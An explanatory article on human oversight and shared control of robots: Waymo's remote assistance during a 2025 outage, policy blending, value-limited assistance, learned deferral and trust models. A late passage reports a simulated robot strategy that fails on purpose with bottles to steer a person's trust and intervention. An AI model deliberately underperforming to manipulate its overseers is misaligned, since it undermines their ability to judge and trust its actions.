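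Such a small team works only if the cars don't all request help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service.

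The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the count as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which could include the same car more than once. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

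The queueing formula doesn't cover a day like this because it assumes that calls are independent, and a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at the same time. Each request also delays more cars as the queue grows. If 30 cars are waiting for an agent and each answer takes 20 seconds, answering one more car ahead of them adds a combined 10 minutes to their waits. A confirmation worth requesting on a quiet day may not be worth that delay. A rule with a fixed threshold can't account for this, but one that adjusts for queue length could.

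Waymo has since created a system to prioritize problems. It can also notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic signals. However, this also removes a human check on the cars' decisions there.

The check is not always reliable. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked an agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash, but the request made the outcome worse. Outsiders can't tell how often agents prevent mistakes and how often they cause them, because Waymo withholds the share of requests in which an answer changes what the car does.

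## Shared autonomy: deciding while human and robot both act

After a handover, the operator has sole control until control returns to the policy. Under shared autonomy, the operator gives commands while the policy proposes actions, and the system combines the two into one movement many times a second. The system can therefore measure the disagreement between operator and policy whenever the operator gives a command, instead of predicting it as SafeDAgger does.

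However, the measurement is harder to interpret. Switching rules based on disagreement treat the operator's action as correct, but in shared autonomy the operator may be steering a seven-jointed arm with a small joystick, and the robot is there partly because such commands are imprecise. Suppose the robot is moving towards a nearby cup and the joystick points 20 degrees to the left of it. The operator could be aiming badly at that cup, in which case the robot should correct the movement, but the same disagreement would appear if the operator were aiming well at a second cup further away and the robot, having misread the goal, should give way.

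### Blending by confidence in the goal

One way to settle control is to average the two actions. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier methods fit one formula, which they call policy blending:

executed action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the operator's command, P is the robot's action toward the operator's predicted goal, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They argue that α should depend on the robot's confidence in that prediction.

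The simplest guess is the goal nearest to the operator's current input. A better method also uses the path so far. It assumes that people rarely make long detours, so with equally likely goals, the probability of each goal is proportional to

exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal − lowest cost from the start to the goal))

Suppose the cost is distance and the operator has moved 5 units. Goal 1 was 10 units from the start and is now 7 away, while goal 2 was 12 from the start and is now 7.5 away. The path so far adds a detour of 2 units if the operator is heading to goal 1, but only 0.5 if heading to goal 2. Goal 2 therefore has a probability of about 82% of being the intended goal, even though goal 1 is nearer.

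Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of turning confidence into α. Timid assistance increased α with confidence but never gave the robot full control. Aggressive assistance gave the robot control as soon as confidence passed a threshold, almost like a switch. Eight people moved their own arms to guide a robot arm to one of two objects. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot the goal. In the other half, the robot assumed the goal was the object nearer the person's input, so it was wrong until that input came closer to the right object.

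People finished sooner with timid assistance when the robot was wrong, but every participant finished sooner with aggressive assistance when it was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive assistance is faster overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive assistance lost about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right (0.84/0.16 ≈ 5). The 16% threshold comes from eight students doing these particular tasks, so it could be quite different for another robot.

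People quickly pushed back when the robot headed for the wrong object. The robot's confidence depended on their input, so pushing back lowered it and the robot gave way. But assistance also made the goal harder to infer. People moved less precisely under aggressive assistance, and some didn't notice that they were no longer in control. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), a longer version of the work, adds that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in the operator, and even on who the operator is.

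Averaging the operator's and robot's actions can cause a collision that neither action would cause alone, and better confidence estimates can't fully prevent this. In the earlier example of the post, the operator moves 10 mm forward and 10 mm left, and the robot proposes 10 mm forward and 10 mm right. Averaging these with equal weights sends the gripper straight into the post, even if the robot has identified the goal correctly.

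### Value-limited assistance

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid averaging. Their robot picks the action most like the operator's from among those it considers good enough. An action a is good enough in state s if

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − τ) · Q′(s, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest estimated value, Q′ is the value estimate Q minus the lowest Q of any action in that state, and τ is the tolerance. (Reddy and colleagues call it α, but it works the other way round from the blending weight.) With τ = 0, the robot always takes the action it values most. With τ = 1, it always obeys the operator.

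They tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which a spacecraft must land at a marked site. Each action combines a steering command with the main engine on or off, and the similarity of two actions is the number of parts that match. This example uses invented values and only three of the six possible actions. The highest Q′ is 10, so the cutoff is 8 at a tolerance of 0.2 and 4 at a tolerance of 0.6.

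| Action | Q | Q′ | Good enough at τ = 0.2? | Good enough at τ = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off (operator's command) | −3 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Left, engine on | 2 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Right, engine off | −8 | 0 | No | No |

At the lower tolerance, the lander steers left as the operator wants but also fires the engine. At the higher tolerance, it follows the operator's command unchanged.

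The robot didn't know where the landing site was. Its value network took the operator's command as an input, so it could learn to infer the site from what the operator did. Reddy and colleagues first tried it with programs that imitated flawed pilots:

| Simulated pilot | Landed at the site: alone | With assistance | Crashed: alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
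| Sometimes picks a random action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Only steers towards the site | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

Without a pilot, the robot landed at the site 3% of the time and crashed 16% of the time. The assistance was therefore much better at preventing crashes than at completing landings.

Twelve people then played the game with a tolerance of 0.6. All twelve landed more often and crashed less with assistance than without it. The human-robot pairs landed more often than the robot alone, but also crashed more often. In a smaller test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The robot knew where the pad was but not which object to point at. The tolerance was 1 while a person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the rule worked as a switch. People mostly turned the drone towards the object and then let the robot land it.

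### Overruling a sound command

Value-limited assistance depends on the estimate Q, which may be wrong in states unlike the training data. Suppose the operator's command in the table is actually the best action, because the lander has to drop quickly to reach the site. If the network estimates its value at −6, its Q′ is 2, and the robot fires the engine even at the higher tolerance. In a switching rule, such an error affects only when control passes between human and robot, but here it can block the operator's correction.

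The operator's command can be rejected even when its own estimate is correct. In the table, the command passes at τ = 0.6 with a Q′ of 5. If the network overrates "left, engine on" at 12 instead of 2, the cutoff rises from 4 to 8 and the command fails. Conversely, a lowest value that is far too low can remove most of the protection. If the network gives "right, engine off" a value of −48, the operator's command has a Q′ of 45 and the highest-rated action has 50, so the command passes even at τ = 0.2.

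A higher tolerance makes the robot less likely to overrule the operator wrongly, but it lets through more real mistakes. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a stricter condition, under which the robot overrules the operator only if its own action has a higher expected return for every possible goal. With two cups on a table, the robot would accept a command that suits either cup but overrule one that drives the arm into the post. This protects the operator when the robot has misread the goal, but less so when the value network is wrong about the state, because the same error could affect the estimates for all the goals.

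### Learning when to defer

In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021), the robot learns when to follow the operator. It has a separate sub-policy for each possible goal, and each one proposes a movement. If the proposals all point the same way, the robot can act without knowing the goal. If they split, as they do between two objects or in front of an obstacle, Oh and colleagues want the operator to choose.

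The system represents each proposal as a bell-shaped curve around a circle of directions, with a width that depends on the robot's confidence in that goal. It adds the curves together and checks how many peaks the result has. During training, the network that chooses the final action gets one of two rewards:

- With several peaks, the reward is −‖aₒ − a‖², where aₒ is the operator's action and a is the final one. This teaches the network to follow the operator.
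- With one peak, the reward is −‖aᵣ − a‖², where aᵣ is the proposal for the true goal, minus a penalty for moving at a different speed from the operator. This teaches it to follow the robot.

The network also gains points for reaching the goal and loses them for collisions. The system computes the rewards after each episode, when the operator's intended object is known.

Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm and programs in place of people. One program added small or large random errors to good commands, one headed straight for the goal regardless of the obstacle, and one misjudged where the goal was. Each of the four conditions had 15 episodes, and the totals below combine all four.

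| | Reached the goal | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator program alone | 42/60 | 8/60 |
| Trained only on goals and collisions | 40/60 | 14/60 |
| Trained with the disagreement rewards too | 49/60 | 2/60 |

Nearly all the improvement over direct control came from two operator programs, one that ignored the obstacle and one that misjudged the goal. The program that made random errors reached the goal in 28 of 30 episodes both with and without assistance. The programs could not resist the robot or adapt to it, as Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did.

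### Generative policies as assistants

Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models don't need a list of possible goals. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats the operator's command as an expert's action with noise added. A network trained on demonstrations removes the noise in a single step, which takes about 1 to 2 milliseconds. The designer chooses how much noise to assume, and that amount stays fixed throughout the task. Assuming more noise moves the command closer to what the experts did.

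Ten people used a real robot arm to put pegs into holes, seeing only through a side-mounted camera. They succeeded in 67% of trials without assistance and 83% with it, and the average time fell from 28 to 24 seconds. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on very uniform demonstrations may "correct" a movement that is safe but unusual. Value-limited assistance has a similar problem with actions that are safe but have a low estimated value. Sun and colleagues suggest adjusting the strength of the correction to how skilled each command is.

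*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines switching with mixing. The operator gives a spoken instruction, and an unmodified π0.5 model moves the arm. When a camera-based detector recognises that a grasp or release is near, and the model is about to open or close the gripper, the system prompts the operator for help. The operator can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

During these moments, the joystick command steers the model's action generation. The system treats the command u as an imprecise measurement of the action a that the operator wants:

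p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) · p(a)

Here p(a) is how likely the model is to choose action a by itself, and p(u | a) is how likely the operator is to give command u when wanting action a. Suppose the model would pass a post 10 mm to the left or 10 mm to the right with equal probability, give or take 1 mm, and the operator pushes 4 mm to the right. If the designer assumes commands are accurate to about 3 mm, the most likely action is 9.4 mm to the right. Equal blending would give 3 mm to the left if the model chose to pass on the left.

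The assumed accuracy determines whether the operator's command or the model's prediction has more influence on the action. At 0.3 mm, the most likely action would be about 4.5 mm to the right, close to the command. The 9.4 mm answer helps if the operator meant "go right", but is wrong if the operator wanted exactly 4 mm because of a cable that the model doesn't account for. Song and colleagues say their method assumes that corrections resemble something the model might do, and they suggest returning to plain joystick control when the corrections don't.

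Seventeen novices used *Assistron* to tidy a table in five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91% of the subtasks with *Assistron* and 96% with the joystick alone. The model following spoken instructions alone completed 14%. *Assistron* took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), but people gave input for only about 183 of the 325 seconds. They reported less mental and physical effort with *Assistron* than with the joystick, but also less trust in it.

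*I See What You Want* (2026) describes a system that switches control from the operator to the robot partway through a task instead of mixing their actions. The operator starts the task by remote control, a model infers the goal from the camera history, and a vision-language-action model finishes the task with that goal as its instruction. The system has to infer the goal correctly before the switch, because afterward it has no operator commands to correct it.

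### Trust and the willingness to step in

Less trust in a robot isn't necessarily bad. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person could stop it and move any object themselves. People intervened less as their trust rose, especially with the glass.

Their model of this behaviour is simple. A person who thinks the robot will succeed with probability b leaves it alone with probability

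S(b · gain from success + (1 − b) · loss from failure)

where S is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% at zero, and b rises with trust. The glass was worth 3 points if the robot moved it and −9 if the robot dropped it, while an intervention scored 0. With b = 0.5, the model predicts an intervention 95% of the time. With b = 0.9, the figure is 14%. A dropped bottle cost nothing, so people had little reason to intervene even if they distrusted the robot. The model fitted the data only slightly better than one without trust, partly because people varied so much.

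In a further experiment, the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. In an online test with 201 people, participants intervened on the glass 31% less when the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last than when it started with the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, the reduction was 71%.

The same effect is dangerous if the robot is good at bottles and bad at glasses. After seeing it succeed with the bottles, the operator would stop intervening just before help is needed. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The strategy that maximised the team's score sometimes had the robot fail with the bottles on purpose so that the person would step in for the glass. It scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a strategy that maximised trust. A warning would get the same result more simply, but their robot couldn't speak.

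This matters for any system where the operator's input is the main safeguard. Smooth assistance may also hide how much the robot is doing, as it did from the people who didn't realise Dragan and Srinivasa's robot had taken over.

### Mixing or switching

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared mixing and switching directly, using π0.5 and a gamepad. The policy had full control whenever the operator gave no input. When the operator did, the system used one of three rules:

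- **Takeover:** the operator's command replaces the policy's action.
- **Equal blending:** each gets a weight of 0.5.
- **Agreement weighting:** the policy's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two actions.

Under agreement weighting, the policy has almost full control when its action and the operator's point the same way, and the operator has almost full control when they point in opposite directions. Strong disagreement is thus treated as the robot's mistake, whereas value-limited assistance may treat it as the operator's. The weights are equal at 90 degrees, which is exactly the angle between the left and right routes around the post, so the robot also drives into the post under this rule. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem with obstacles.

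Fourteen people tried the rules in simulation and 13 on a real arm. Workload is a questionnaire score from 0 to 100.

| | Policy alone | Operator alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8% | 44% | 66% | 44% | 75% |
| Success, real arm | 8% | 35% | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| Time with operator input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
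| Workload, simulation | – | 49 | 32 | 53 | 31 |
| Workload, real arm | – | 54 | 36 | 39 | 41 |

Equal blending was no better than the operator alone in simulation, probably because one task required people to keep moving against the policy, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. Takeover did best on the real arm. Zhou and colleagues compared each rule with the operator alone rather than with the other rules, so it is uncertain which of the top two is better. But the results give no reason to think that mixing is generally better than letting the operator take over.

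Mixing human and robot actions makes the most sense when the operator knows the goal and the robot is better at the movement, as in peg insertion. If both actions serve the same goal and differ only in precision, a blend of the two is usually safe. Nobody has to take over midway, and the system doesn't need hysteresis to keep control from switching rapidly back and forth. Mixing also suits people who can give only coarse commands, because the robot can control the remaining joints.

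Switching control between the human and the robot is safer than sharing it when they have different plans, since half of each plan may be worse than either. Switching also leaves a clear record of who chose each action, which matters if the policy will learn from the operator. With *SAPS*, people gave input less than half of the time but had to watch the whole time, whereas robot-gated switching leaves the operator free between calls.

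Human and robot input can also be combined at different levels. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* argues that shared control often takes control away from the driver at critical moments, especially in cluttered places. It proposes combining the driver's and the robot's input when choosing where a wheelchair goes next, rather than combining their motor commands.

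Some operators may prefer to keep control even when assistance improves their results. Zhou and colleagues also tested their rules with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience controlling robots. On the real arm, he finished about 16% faster with assistance and succeeded equally often. But he reported a lower workload without it and ranked full manual control first.
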